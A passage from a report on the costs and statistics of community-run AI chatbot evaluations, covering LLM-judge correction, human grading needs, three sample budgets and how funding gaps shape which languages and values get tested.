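A poor judge can make the result less precise if the charity uses the simple correction without the weight (λ = 1). When the human and AI grades have the same spread, this correction multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r), so any correlation r below 0.5 gives a less precise result than human grades alone. With a correlation of 0.13, the charity would have to read 74% more answers for the same precision than it would without the judge.

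*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly argues that human grades are essential for removing the bias, and that a corrected judge beats human grading alone only under some conditions. These depend on how often the judge passes good answers, how often it fails bad ones, and how good the tested model is. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges* cites another study's finding that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, correction can at most halve the number of human grades needed. Communities testing the newest model will often be in this position, because they can't buy a much stronger judge.

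The r² result assumes that people read a random sample of the answers that the score covers, since a sample of suspicious-looking answers would exaggerate the judge's errors. It also assumes that the judge, its instructions and the rubric stay the same throughout, and that each answer in the sample comes from a different question. Anyone who uses human grades to improve the judge's instructions needs a separate set of human grades for the correction, because the judge will look more accurate on the examples that shaped its instructions than on new ones.

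The method also assumes the human grades are correct. If advisers overlook an invented legal requirement, the corrected score won't account for it either. And the correction applies only to an average, so it doesn't show which of the answers that no person read are wrong.

A judge can help find those answers even if it does little to improve the estimate of the average. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 answers contain a serious failure, and a judge flags 48 of them along with 147 harmless answers. Its flags have a correlation of about 0.43 with the true grades, which would save at most 18% of the human grading. But advisers who read the 195 flagged answers would find 48 serious failures in 16 hours, while 195 random answers would contain about four. They would still need to read a random sample of the unflagged answers, which contain the other 12 failures.

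### How many human grades are enough

It takes about 50 human grades to decide whether an AI judge is worth using, then roughly 65 more per model to get a corrected score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a judge is worth using if r², the squared correlation between its grades and human grades, is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63), and too poor to use if r² is below 0.2 (about 0.45). The paper's software requires at least 15 human grades to calculate a correction.

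Fifteen answers are too few to assess an AI judge. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.7 on 15 answers is compatible with a true value from 0.29 to 0.89. On 50 answers the range is 0.52 to 0.82, which rules out a judge too poor to use. If the measured correlation on 50 answers is 0.13, the true value is probably below 0.4, and the charity can drop the judge from its averages with some confidence.

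The number of answers people have to read to estimate the score itself depends on the margin of error. The table shows that number for a margin of ±8 points on a model that passes 80% of the time. The charity has only 200 questions, which makes its judge's average uncertain, so the judge reduces the reading by a fraction smaller than r².

| Correlation with human grades | Readings per model, unlimited AI grades | Readings per model, 200 questions | Readings for five models, 200 questions |
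|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 96 | 96 | 480 |
| 0.13 | 94 | 95 | 475 |
| 0.45 | 77 | 85 | 425 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 64 | 320 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 30 | 150 |

With a correlation of 0.7, the charity needs 50 readings to choose the judge and 320 to correct its scores, or 370 in all. That is 110 fewer than it would need without a judge, which saves about nine hours at five minutes per reading. At $50 an hour, the saving is about $460, which is easily enough to pay for a cheap judge but could disappear with an expensive one that reasons at length. With a correlation of 0.13, the charity would need 45 more readings than if it had relied on people from the start.

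An AI judge saves more money when there are many questions, as there might be for a helpline with thousands of past queries, and when the experts who read the answers are expensive. A small charity with 200 questions and willing advisers may reasonably use a judge only to find answers that deserve a closer look.

The check has to be repeated when the judge changes, which can happen without any action by the community. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September 2026 it would send every request for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash instead. A charity that used V4 Pro as its judge would then have received grades from a different model. If it had kept its 50 answers and their human grades, it could repeat the check by running the new judge on the same answers for a few cents. Dealing with a new version of a tested model costs more, because the model produces new answers and people have to read a fresh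 sample of them.

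## Staff time, hosting and three complete budgets

Besides paying for answers, AI judges and reviewers, a community needs someone to get the software working, remove clients' names from the questions, put the results online and notice when a company replaces a model. People's time makes up between 79% and 98% of the total cost in the three full budgets below, which cover a tenancy test, a health test and a test of an agent.

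### A person to set up the software

Someone who has programmed a chatbot test before could probably program another in two days. A beginner would take longer, mostly because of small problems, such as a reply being marked as a fail only because a length limit cut it off mid-sentence.

An agent test takes much more work, because the agent needs somewhere to act. The charity can't let it submit practice claims to a real benefits office, so an engineer has to build a copy of the form that resets after every run. Specialists find this kind of work slow too. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* estimated that it might take weeks to move the organisation's existing evaluations to Inspect, a free evaluation toolkit from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

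Two funding requests show what engineers in this field cost. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* put the cost of about three full-time staff at £90,000 for three months. That is £30,000 each, or about $78 an hour for a 40-hour week at $1.35 to the pound, an average that includes managers. In *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, posted on the fundraising site Manifund, an engineer asks for another $10,000 to cover the next month, or about $58 an hour. A commercial contractor may well charge more than either.

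Few small communities employ such a person. In the *Annual Return 2024 analysis report* (2026) from the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, only 47.56% of charities had any paid workers. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *5 Key Findings From Our Nonprofit Technology Survey* (2025), which covered more than 350 American nonprofit leaders, 64% cited a lack of in-house expertise as a barrier to using technology, and 62% cited a lack of time to vet new tools properly. A chatbot test needs only one capable employee or board volunteer, and according to the survey report, a single such person can make a dramatic difference to a small organisation.

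### Protecting clients' questions

Real casework makes good test questions, but the information in it belongs to the clients. In Britain and the European Union, data protection law stops applying to a question only when nobody can reasonably work out whom it is about. Replacing a name with a code isn't enough. A question about a family of eight living above a small town's only bakery identifies the family without naming anyone.

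Two of the five health organisations in the Samiksha pilot gave the researchers real questions from their chatbots, with the users' informed consent. Hamna and colleagues then filtered the questions several times to remove personal details, duplicates and messages that made no sense. This is harder for a tenants' charity, because the answer often depends on the details it would like to remove. Moving every date in a case by the same number of days hides the real dates but keeps the notice period the same length.

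A second adviser can check 200 questions in ten hours, at three minutes each. Difficult casework might take ten minutes a question, and a written risk assessment would bring the total to about 40 hours. Advisers can avoid most of this work by inventing questions that combine features of several cases, though these take longer to write and may lose the unusual phrasing of the originals. The agent test should use invented claimants regardless, because benefits forms require a date of birth and bank details.

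### Storage and a results page

Text takes up very little storage space. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) published 2.5 billion tokens of records from 21,730 agent runs. At about four characters a token, that is 10 gigabytes, so 1,200 runs would take up around half a gigabyte. The tenants' charity's 3,000 questions and answers would fit in about 12 megabytes. Samiksha's 12,150 voice notes, at 30 seconds each, need more space, about 1.5 gigabytes at ordinary speech quality.

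A charity that already has a website can add a results page for almost nothing. The budgets allow $50 to $300 for the tenancy test and more for the others, because the health test needs somewhere for members to record their grades and the agent test needs rented computers. If each of 1,200 runs took ten minutes, one computer would need more than eight days to do them one after another. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut their testing time from weeks to hours.

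### What it took to maintain inspect_evals

Abbas and colleagues provide the best record of upkeep. They describe the first eight months of maintaining inspect_evals, their public collection of more than 70 evaluations that anyone with Inspect can run.

Volunteers did much of the programming, in groups that lasted five weeks. Each group had one technical project manager for every five to ten engineers. The volunteers spent a week learning the process, then wrote a plan that the manager and another volunteer reviewed before any programming started. They checked each other's work in pairs, and people read the records to make sure that a broken tool hadn't caused a model's failures. Even with volunteers, the project needed funding from UK AISI, which paid for development and maintenance, and from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, which supported the coordination of the volunteers.

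Reproducing published results was hard. The team ran leading models on part of each evaluation and expected scores within 5% of the originals. Larger gaps were fairly common, because the original researchers often hadn't published the temperature or the exact version of the service they had used. The team had to investigate each gap and repeat the manual tests after every update to an evaluation. A community that records its settings the first time avoids this work when it repeats an evaluation a year later.

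Arcadia Impact, which manages the collection, valued its work between January and September 2025 at about £110,000, including some related projects. By then the collection had more than 90 evaluations. UK AISI's next contract paid £53,000 for three months, which covered 1.2 full-time staff. Arcadia Impact had asked for enough to employ three. It calculated that answering most bug reports and contributions within three days took at least 68 hours of engineers' time, apparently per week, and it expected to have fewer than 45. At the £90,000 a quarter it wanted, each evaluation would cost about £4,000 ($5,400) a year, though that money would also pay for adding new ones.

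Much of the work came from changes in other people's software. Some evaluations stopped working when a widely used Hugging Face package moved to version 4.0.0. Arcadia Impact also warns of evaluations that start to behave differently without anyone noticing, which is worse because the scores still look normal. Inspect keeps changing too. UK AISI's release notes list breaking changes on 28 October 2026, and a newer entry deals with blank options in multiple-choice questions that shifted the answer letters, which could cause right answers to be marked wrong.

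Inspect Evals stopped accepting new evaluation code on 8 May 2026 because, according to its *About the Register*, maintaining more than 120 evaluations in a single package was "not sustainable". Authors now keep new evaluations in their own online folders and the project lists them, so a community that contributes a test today has to maintain it.

A small community's test should be much easier to maintain than most of the evaluations in the collection. Many of those need tools and isolated computing environments, while the tenancy test is a spreadsheet of questions and criteria with a short program attached. If the program breaks, a volunteer can write another. The charity should keep the questions, the criteria and every answer in files that don't depend on any particular software.

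### Assumptions behind the three budgets

The tenancy test follows the charity's full design. The health test is the same size as the Samiksha pilot, but its budget also includes payments to the partner organisations and doctors to check a tenth of the answers. The agent test runs 50 benefits claims eight times on each of three models, for a total of 1,200 runs. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run, these would cost about $2,200.

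Filling in a form online is closest to the leaderboard's web navigation tasks. Ndzomga reports a median cost of $0.92 for these, with a range from $0.02 to $5.37. The low case uses the median, and the high case uses the top of the range.

In the table of assumptions, the figure before each slash is for the low case and the figure after it is for the high case. A single figure applies to both cases.

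| Item | Tenancy test | Health test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 200 questions × 5 models × 3 repeats = 3,000 answers | 810 questions × 3 models = 2,430 answers, plus 2,430 comparisons | 50 tasks × 3 models × 8 repeats = 1,200 runs |
| Staff pay per hour | Advisers $30 / $50; engineer $60 / $80 | Coordinators $5 / $30; researchers $10 / $50; engineer $15 / $80 | Advisers $30 / $50; engineer $60 / $80 |
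| Questions and criteria | 20 / 40 minutes per question | Members write questions for 10 rupees each / in 10 minutes each at $12 an hour; five partners give 10 hours each at $10 / $50 an hour | 1 / 2 hours per task |
| Answers or runs | $127 at half price / at full price and bought twice | Open-weight / top-priced models, with three times the tokens of English | $0.92 / $5.37 per run |
| AI judges | Two; cheapest / most expensive arrangement | Two; cheapest / most expensive model | None, because a program checks the form |
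| Human review | 370 / 600 readings, 5 minutes each | Members grade everything once, for 20 rupees a task / at $12 an hour (5 minutes per answer, 3 per comparison); doctors check 243 answers, 10 minutes each, at $8 / $125 an hour | Advisers examine 60 / 240 runs, 10 / 15 minutes each |
| Technical work | 15 / 60 hours | 80 hours | 40 / 160 hours |
| Privacy | 10 / 40 hours | 40 hours, by coordinators | 2 / 10 hours |
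| Coordination, analysis and writing up | 30 / 100 hours | 780 hours of coordinators, 300 of researchers | 30 / 100 hours |
| Hosting | $50 / $300 | $200 / $1,000 | $50 / $500 |

Engineers' pay in the tenancy and agent tests is based on the two funding requests. Advisers' pay is close to what researchers have paid legal experts. The hours and hosting costs are estimates, which a community should replace with its own figures.

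The two health cases involve the same work in different places. The low case uses Samiksha's piece rates and assumed Indian salaries, while the high case uses pay from richer countries. Both have three coordinators, one for each language, working half-time for 13 weeks on 810 questions. They need this much time because the job includes more than training workers. Samiksha's coordinators also reviewed all the questions and sent some back for revision, and the researchers needed time to turn loosely structured conversations into topics and criteria.

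### The three budgets

The table shows each item's cost and its share of the total. Amounts are given to the nearest dollar so that the columns add up, but the estimates behind them are much rougher.

| Item | Tenancy, low | Tenancy, high | Health, low | Health, high | Agent, low | Agent, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and criteria | $2,000 (39%) | $6,667 (30%) | $593 (6%) | $4,120 (7%) | $1,500 (24%) | $5,000 (15%) |
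| Answers or runs | $64 (1%) | $254 (1%) | $3 (<1%) | $612 (1%) | $1,104 (17%) | $6,444 (19%) |
| AI judges | $3 (<1%) | $490 (2%) | $5 (<1%) | $412 (1%) | $0 | $0 |
| Human review | $925 (18%) | $2,500 (11%) | $1,441 (14%) | $8,951 (15%) | $300 (5%) | $3,000 (9%) |
| Technical work | $900 (18%) | $4,800 (22%) | $1,200 (11%) | $6,400 (10%) | $2,400 (38%) | $12,800 (39%) |
| Privacy | $300 (6%) | $2,000 (9%) | $200 (2%) | $1,200 (2%) | $60 (1%) | $500 (2%) |
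| Coordination, analysis and writing up | $900 (18%) | $5,000 (23%) | $6,900 (65%) | $38,400 (63%) | $900 (14%) | $5,000 (15%) |
| Hosting | $50 (1%) | $300 (1%) | $200 (2%) | $1,000 (2%) | $50 (1%) | $500 (2%) |
| Total | $5,142 | $22,011 | $10,542 | $61,095 | $6,314 | $33,244 |
| One repeat a year later | $1,722 | $6,861 | $3,753 | $22,707 | $2,435 | $14,944 |
| Total as a share of a $217,000 annual budget | 2% | 10% | 5% | 28% | 3% | 15% |
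| Total as a share of a $50,000 annual budget | 10% | 44% | 21% | 122% | 13% | 66% |

Model use, which includes the answers or runs and the AI judges, makes up at most 3% of the cost of either chatbot test. In the low tenancy case, everything else costs $5,075, so model use would reach half the total only if each answer cost $1.69, including grading. The charity's answers cost about four cents each at full price.

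In the agent test, model use is already 17–19% of the total. In the low case, it would exceed half the total if a run cost more than $4.34, which is within the range for web tasks. By October 2026, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data covered 29,923 runs and 54 models, but only nine of the models had been run on every benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes the many missing combinations of model and benchmark to cost.

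If the charity's advisers do the work in their normal hours and a volunteer does the programming, the charity needs only $117 to $1,044 in cash for the tenancy test and $1,154 to $6,944 for the agent test. Model charges make up more than half of the cash cost for the tenancy test and more than 90% for the agent test. This is probably why small groups often ask first for help with model charges, even when their advisers' time costs far more.

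That time still has a cost. The low tenancy case takes about 138 hours of advisers' time, and the high case takes 323, or about nine weeks of one adviser's work.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the low case of each test and changes one assumption at a time.

| Test | Change to the low case | New total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy | Advisers cost $50 an hour instead of $30 | $7,892 | +53% |
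| Tenancy | Technical work takes 60 hours instead of 15 | $7,842 | +53% |
| Tenancy | Coordination takes 100 hours instead of 30 | $7,242 | +41% |
| Tenancy | Each question takes 40 minutes instead of 20 | $7,142 | +39% |
| Tenancy | The most expensive judging arrangement | $5,629 | +9% |
| Tenancy | Answers at full price, bought twice | $5,332 | +4% |
| Health | Coordinators work full-time instead of half-time | $14,442 | +37% |
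| Health | Two members grade everything instead of one | $11,659 | +11% |
| Health | Top-priced models under test | $11,151 | +6% |
| Health | Partner organisations work unpaid | $10,042 | −5% |
| Agent | Technical work takes 160 hours instead of 40 | $13,514 | +114% |
| Agent | Runs cost $5.37 instead of $0.92 | $11,654 | +85% |
| Agent | Runs cost $1.84 instead of $0.92 | $7,418 | +17% |
| Agent | Two repeats instead of eight | $5,486 | −13% |

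The engineer's experience affects the cost of the tenancy test far more than the choice of models does. An engineer who needs 60 hours instead of 15 adds $2,700, about 20 times the full price of the charity's answers. A group can lower this risk cheaply by borrowing a working program from another group and changing only the questions.

Paying the five health organisations adds only $500 to the low case. Coordination is the main expense and the hardest to cut when the question writers are new to the work. An experienced group might need fewer hours.

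Building the practice form is the largest cost in the agent test. Reducing the repeats from eight to two would save $828, but the charity would then learn little about whether the agent fills in the same claim correctly every time. It would save more by sharing a practice form with other advice charities, since they all use the same form.

### Repeating the test

Repeating the test costs between about a third and just under half as much as the original. This estimate assumes that the community pays again for all the answers, grading, human review and hosting, pays for a quarter of the original technical work and coordination, and replaces a tenth of the questions because the law or the advice has changed.

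When the agent test is repeated, model use becomes the largest item, at 45% of the cost in the low case and 43% in the high case, because the practice form already exists. When the tenancy test is repeated, model use remains a small item and human review is the largest.

Companies release new models several times a year. Repeating the full tenancy test four times a year would cost about $6,900 in the low case, more than the original test. But if only one of the five products has changed, the charity needs just 600 new answers, which cost about $13 at half price, and 64 new readings, which cost $160 in advisers' time. Running the test and updating the page would take perhaps a day of staff time, so the charity can afford to do this whenever a popular app gets a new model.

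If a company withdraws a model, the charity can't ask it any more questions, but advisers can still grade its saved answers against a better rubric later. They can also compare them with the replacement's answers to the same questions to find out whether the new model gives worse advice.

### Comparison with a small nonprofit's budget

A tenants' charity with a few paid advisers might have an income of £100,000 to £250,000 a year. The Charity Commission's *Charities by income band* (2026) lists 18,623 charities in that range, with an average income of about £160,600, or $217,000. The tenancy test would cost 2–10% of that average. But the median charity among the 171,474 on the register in May 2026 had an income between £10,000 and £25,000, so even in the low case the test would cost at least 15% of its income.

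American nonprofits are similar. *The 'invisible majority'* (Sato, 2025) found that 60% have annual budgets below $50,000. For a group with $50,000 a year, the low tenancy case would cost 10% of its annual budget and the high health case would cost more than its whole budget. The low health case is harder to compare with these budgets because it uses Indian pay, and an Indian nonprofit's budget would be smaller too.

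Technology budgets give a stricter comparison. Most of the nonprofits in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's survey spent less than 3% of their budgets on technology. For the $217,000 charity, 3% is about $6,500, and the low tenancy case would use nearly four-fifths of that. For a $50,000 nonprofit, 3% is $1,500, which wouldn't cover the full cost of any of the three tests but would cover the cash costs of the tenancy test and of the low agent case. Many small charities have no spare money to add. Charities with incomes under £500,000 together spent £290 million more than they received in 2024, according to the Charity Commission.

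Rules for setting aside evaluation money don't help much either. BetterEvaluation's *Determine and secure resources* gives common estimates of 5% to 20% of a programme's costs. *Education Project Evaluation*, from NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, gives about 10% as the usual federal recommendation. At 10%, the low tenancy case would suit a project of about $51,000, but the charity has no such project. Its renters use free apps that other organisations built, so there is no programme budget to take a share of.

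A group that builds its own chatbot does have a development budget, and evaluation may need far more than 10% of it. hamel.dev's *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?* (2025) describes consulting projects in which 60–80% of development time went on evaluation and error analysis. That figure includes ordinary debugging, so it isn't directly comparable with the funders' percentages, but it suggests that a chatbot grant that sets aside 10% for evaluation would leave much of the checking unfunded.

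All these comparisons leave out groups that don't appear on any register. Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed (2026), in *AMINA*, interviewed 27 people who run charitable groups among Iranian immigrants. Many such groups are informal and organise through Telegram, a messaging app, with volunteers and donors spread across several countries. These groups often have no annual accounts to compare with a $5,142 test. Support for nonprofits usually requires formal status, so an unregistered group may also be unable to get free software or technical help that would lower the cost.

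## How cost affects whose values are measured

A $5,142 tenancy test would take a tenth of a $50,000 nonprofit's annual budget, so many small groups will go without one. If companies mainly improve their models on whatever somebody tests, the groups that can afford tests will have more influence over how the models behave. The argument has four premises:

1. An evaluation costs about the same however many people benefit from it.
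2. A small group therefore pays more per person than a large one.
3. Results are usually public, so each group gains by waiting for another to pay.
4. Developers improve what somebody measures.

If all four premises are true, the standards of larger and richer groups will shape the models that everyone uses. The cost-per-person arithmetic is sound. The premise about developers is the weakest, because they seem to ignore many of the tests that communities and researchers have already made.

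### Cost per person and the reward for waiting

A $10,000 test costs $5 per speaker for a language with 2,000 speakers and $0.0005 per speaker for one with 20 million. The smaller language's test needs as many questions for the same margin of error, and it may cost more because fewer people are available to write the questions and grade the answers.

Differences in AI use widen the cost gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts AI use at over 50% of the population in some countries but probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If a tenth of the small language's 2,000 speakers and half of the large language's 20 million use AI, the same test costs $50 per user in the small language and $0.001 in the large one.

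A test can be worth its cost even when the cost per person is high. Suppose the 2,000 speakers belong to 20 associations of 100 members each, and good advice on which chatbot to trust is worth $8 to each member. The test is then worth $16,000 and costs $10,000. But each association's members together gain only $800, so no association will pay for the test alone. Every association would gain if each paid $500, but any one of them would gain more by keeping its $500 and reading the results the other 19 had paid for. Economists call such results a public good, because those who pay can't easily keep others from using them, and one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others.

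Waiting makes sense only if someone else might run the same test. A tenants' charity in New South Wales can hope that another local charity will test chatbots on the state's tenancy law, but a Scottish charity's test won't help it. For very local groups, then, other groups' waiting is a smaller problem than having too few members to share the cost. Groups are more tempted to wait when many of them need the same test, as advice charities do when they all deal with one national benefits system.

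Even when an evaluation costs only a twentieth of a cent for each of a language's 20 million speakers, a government, university or company pays the whole bill. A small language with a supportive ministry may therefore be well tested while a large one with no such backer goes untested.

### Which languages and subjects get tests

The number of speakers explains only part of why some languages have more AI models than others. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counts the models for each language on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained about 30% of the variation in the number of models, with both measured on logarithmic scales. A language with ten times as many speakers typically had about twice as many models.

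Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Based on the overall trend, Igbo would have nearly five times as many as Breton. Chittagonian has about 13 million speakers and one model. A $10,000 test in Chittagonian would cost less than a tenth of a cent per speaker, so a high cost per speaker can't explain why the language has only one model.

Institutional support seems to matter more. The languages with surprisingly many models are overwhelmingly European and include several Saami languages. Occhini and colleagues attribute this to the European Union's support for minority languages. Developers' tastes matter too. In 2013, Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, an invented language, when Somali, Cantonese and Igbo had none.

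These figures cover models, but the researchers found a similar concentration when they counted benchmarks in published papers. The 30% figure also leaves out languages with no models, for which having few speakers may matter more. This evidence suggests that a group's wealth and official status predict its coverage better than its size does.

Researchers pay for many of the existing tests. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 with tests in languages other than English. They excluded English-only tests, but English was still the most common language. Institutions in China, India, Germany, Britain and the United States produced at least 40% of the tests.

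The benchmarks would have cost more than $11 million, or about $5,400 per paper, if each example cost ten cents. Samiksha's workers earned about ten cents for writing each question, but coordination cost far more than writing, so the true total is probably much higher.

A language can appear in many benchmarks and still get little useful testing. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages and sorted their contents into 15 kinds of task. The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds. The 160 least-resourced languages typically had tests for one to three, most often translation or text classification, and almost none had a safety test.

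English safety tests are a poor substitute for tests in a community's own language. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, tested the filters that developers use to catch harmful text. Every family of filters scored highest in English, so a community that relied on the English results would overestimate its protection.

Coverage is also uneven within a subject. *InclusionMed* (2026) screened 388 medical benchmarks for a new index of health AI, kept four and added one of its own. These five mainly test the work of clinicians, medical researchers and administrators, and none is mainly about the needs of patients and the public. The project dropped four other shortlisted tests because models scored too high or too similarly on them. Dropping such tests makes sense for ranking models, but a patients' group would still want to know which ordinary questions the models get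 wrong.

### What developers measure and act on

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of tests by developers and tests by outsiders. The researchers collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They scored the sources on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and whether a model works equally well for different groups. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 results with little explanation and 3 enough detail to understand the results.

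Developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers selected sources. They searched for outside work on these subjects, so they mostly found sources that covered them in detail, but they scored developers' reports whether or not the reports mentioned the subjects. The scores also measure how fully a source describes a test, not how good the test is. Even so, the developers' average was below the score for a vague mention.

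Money explains only some of the differences between developers. BigScience, an open research collaboration, averaged 2.33 on whether models work equally well for different groups, compared with 1.33 for Google, 1.18 for OpenAI and 0.67 for Anthropic. Google and Meta had the highest averages of 16 developers across all seven subjects, at 1.30 and 1.18, but BigScience's 0.86 was above OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51.

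Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One, from a for-profit company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said bias wasn't a priority and the company downplayed it in the current political climate. Ten interviews can't represent the whole industry, but they suggest that a small community would be at a disadvantage even if somebody gave it a free test, because a company has less to lose from failing 2,000 speakers than from failing 20 million.

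The benchmarks that AI developers advertise come mostly from companies and universities. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the benchmarks' authors, 43.9% worked in industry, 39.0% in academia and 10.1% at nonprofits. Many of the nonprofit authors came from the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation rather than a community group. Among benchmarks published in 2025 and used by Western developers, the industry share was 64.5%.

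Developers report few tests of social bias, and those tests are narrow. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Three included results on BBQ, a set of English-language questions about stereotypes that matter in the United States. Two of those three included no other bias test, and the third included one other. A model could do well on BBQ and still repeat prejudices about caste when answering in Tamil.

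Existing community tests are the most direct way to check whether developers improve their models on what somebody measures. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked at 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% reported no multilingual tests. Developers reported no result for 93% of the possible pairings of a model with a multilingual dataset. They almost never reported results on AfroBench, IrokoBench or MILU, which the researchers class as written in local languages rather than translated. Only four releases reported multilingual safety tests: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Command A and Tiny Aya.

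Somebody had already paid for those tests, so cost can't explain why developers left them out. But companies may use tests without reporting them, and Baack and colleagues doubt that the highlighted benchmarks reflect everything companies run internally. Companies may also report more in future, because the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, made at the India AI Impact Summit, call for stronger multilingual and contextual evaluation.

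Developers work hard to do well on tests that bring sales or prestige. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the suspicion that some developers chose training examples closely resembling SWE-bench, a popular coding test. The premise is therefore more plausible if it is narrowed to say that developers improve what they choose to measure. A community that pays for a test still has to persuade developers to use it.

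### How cost changes what a test contains

Groups that can't afford a full test may settle for a cheaper one that measures something else. In the low tenancy budget, writing the questions, protecting clients' privacy and grading the answers cost $3,228 of the $5,142 total. A group that machine-translated someone else's multiple-choice test would avoid nearly all of that expense, cutting its bill by about 63%.

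Translation is a common way to save money. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each language in each dataset separately and found that 56% of the entries were translated from English, 36% were originally written in the language, and 8% were partly adapted. Wu and colleagues found that 61.4% of benchmarks weren't translated, but they counted by paper, so a dataset translated into 50 languages would count once in their figures and 50 times in Uppadhyay and colleagues'.

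How a test is translated also depends on money. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) notes that professional translators cost more and take longer than software. Even a perfect Hindi translation of a question about American eviction law shows only that a model can read Hindi, when an Indian renter needs to know whether it gets Indian law right.

Locally made tests can also predict people's opinions of models better than translated ones. Wu and colleagues found that scores on a local Chinese test had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgments of the models, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated tests. Squaring the correlations shows that the local test accounted for 46% of the variation in those judgments and the translated tests for 22–24%.

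A model that saw a test's English questions during training may also score too high on translations of them. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation and found them in 45.5% of the model and language pairs they checked on MGSM, a set of translated mathematics problems, but in none on MILU. Translation probably isn't the main cause, because the figure was only 1.7% on Global MMLU, which also relies heavily on translation but is newer. The risk of inflated scores is greatest for a small community that reuses an old, well-known test because it is free.

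Existing exams are a cheap source of local questions. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a benchmark for Polish, describes them as a cost-effective way to test knowledge and reasoning. But exams cover what officials and teachers want candidates to know. A renter using AI is more likely to ask what to do about a text message from the landlord, and to leave out relevant facts.

Multiple-choice questions are popular partly because a program can grade them for free. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) found that few benchmarks test open answers, although most uses of language models involve writing. Of the papers Wu and colleagues collected, 66.5% tested only tasks such as classification, while writing made up 30–45% of what people asked chatbots to do in six languages. A model that picks the correct notice period from four options may still invent a legal requirement when it writes a full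 reply, as Gemini did for the Tenants' Union.

Cost also pushes communities towards a single rubric that hides their disagreements. Suppose 70% of members prefer short answers, 30% prefer longer, more reassuring ones, and a majority vote among graders decides which answer wins. With three randomly chosen graders, those who prefer longer answers will be in the majority 22% of the time, but with nine, only 10% of the time. Hiring more graders makes the overall result more precise and the minority's view harder to see. Scoring the two groups separately avoids this but takes more readings.

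### The critique based on power

Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarks would still favour powerful groups even if everyone could afford to make one. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that ordinary rules and habits can oppress people without anyone intending it. They find four of her five forms of oppression in AI benchmarking.

Exploitation occurs when many researchers work to raise scores on a test and the companies best placed to sell the results collect most of the reward. Marginalisation means shutting people out. Because popular tests mostly reward Western knowledge, a company gains little by paying for data from elsewhere, and researchers who work on other languages get less recognition. Powerlessness means taking part without any say over the terms, as annotators do when they must follow a client's criteria. Cultural imperialism means treating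 one group's standards as neutral and everyone else's as special cases.

Branford and Kraft call the result an avoidable injustice because the leading companies could change it, even though no single actor designed it. They argue that a grant for a community test achieves little if a company still decides which tests count. The community may then get attention only by producing a score that fits existing leaderboards, which pushes it back towards the standard formats it wanted to escape.

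This argument is philosophical and includes no new data. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, offer some evidence from 12 African projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. They distinguish control over the design of an evaluation from control over the computing, data, funding and model access it needs. In the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not these resources were never more than partially independent.

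In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenya influenced what the test contained but had less control over how it worked. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated material in Kiswahili, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing. The published documents don't record Kenya running any models, though this doesn't prove that it was unable to.

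Money could fix part of this problem by paying for computing and access to models, but it wouldn't give communities the right to decide which harms a joint test should cover. Adan and colleagues treat that right as a separate kind of authority from contributing tasks or languages.

Baack and colleagues found that 63.2% of the highlighted benchmarks were each used by only one developer. This weakens the power critique, because Branford and Kraft describe researchers competing on shared standards that they can't escape. A few tests dominate, but beyond those each company chooses what suits it. The companies are still in control, but a community may need to persuade only one of them to adopt its test.

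As a remedy, Branford and Kraft propose regular local evaluations with room for public debate and dissent, but these wouldn't be cheap either. Coordination is already the largest item in the health budget, and more meetings would add to it. A community therefore needs both money and a say in how others use its results.

### Other reasons a test may be missing

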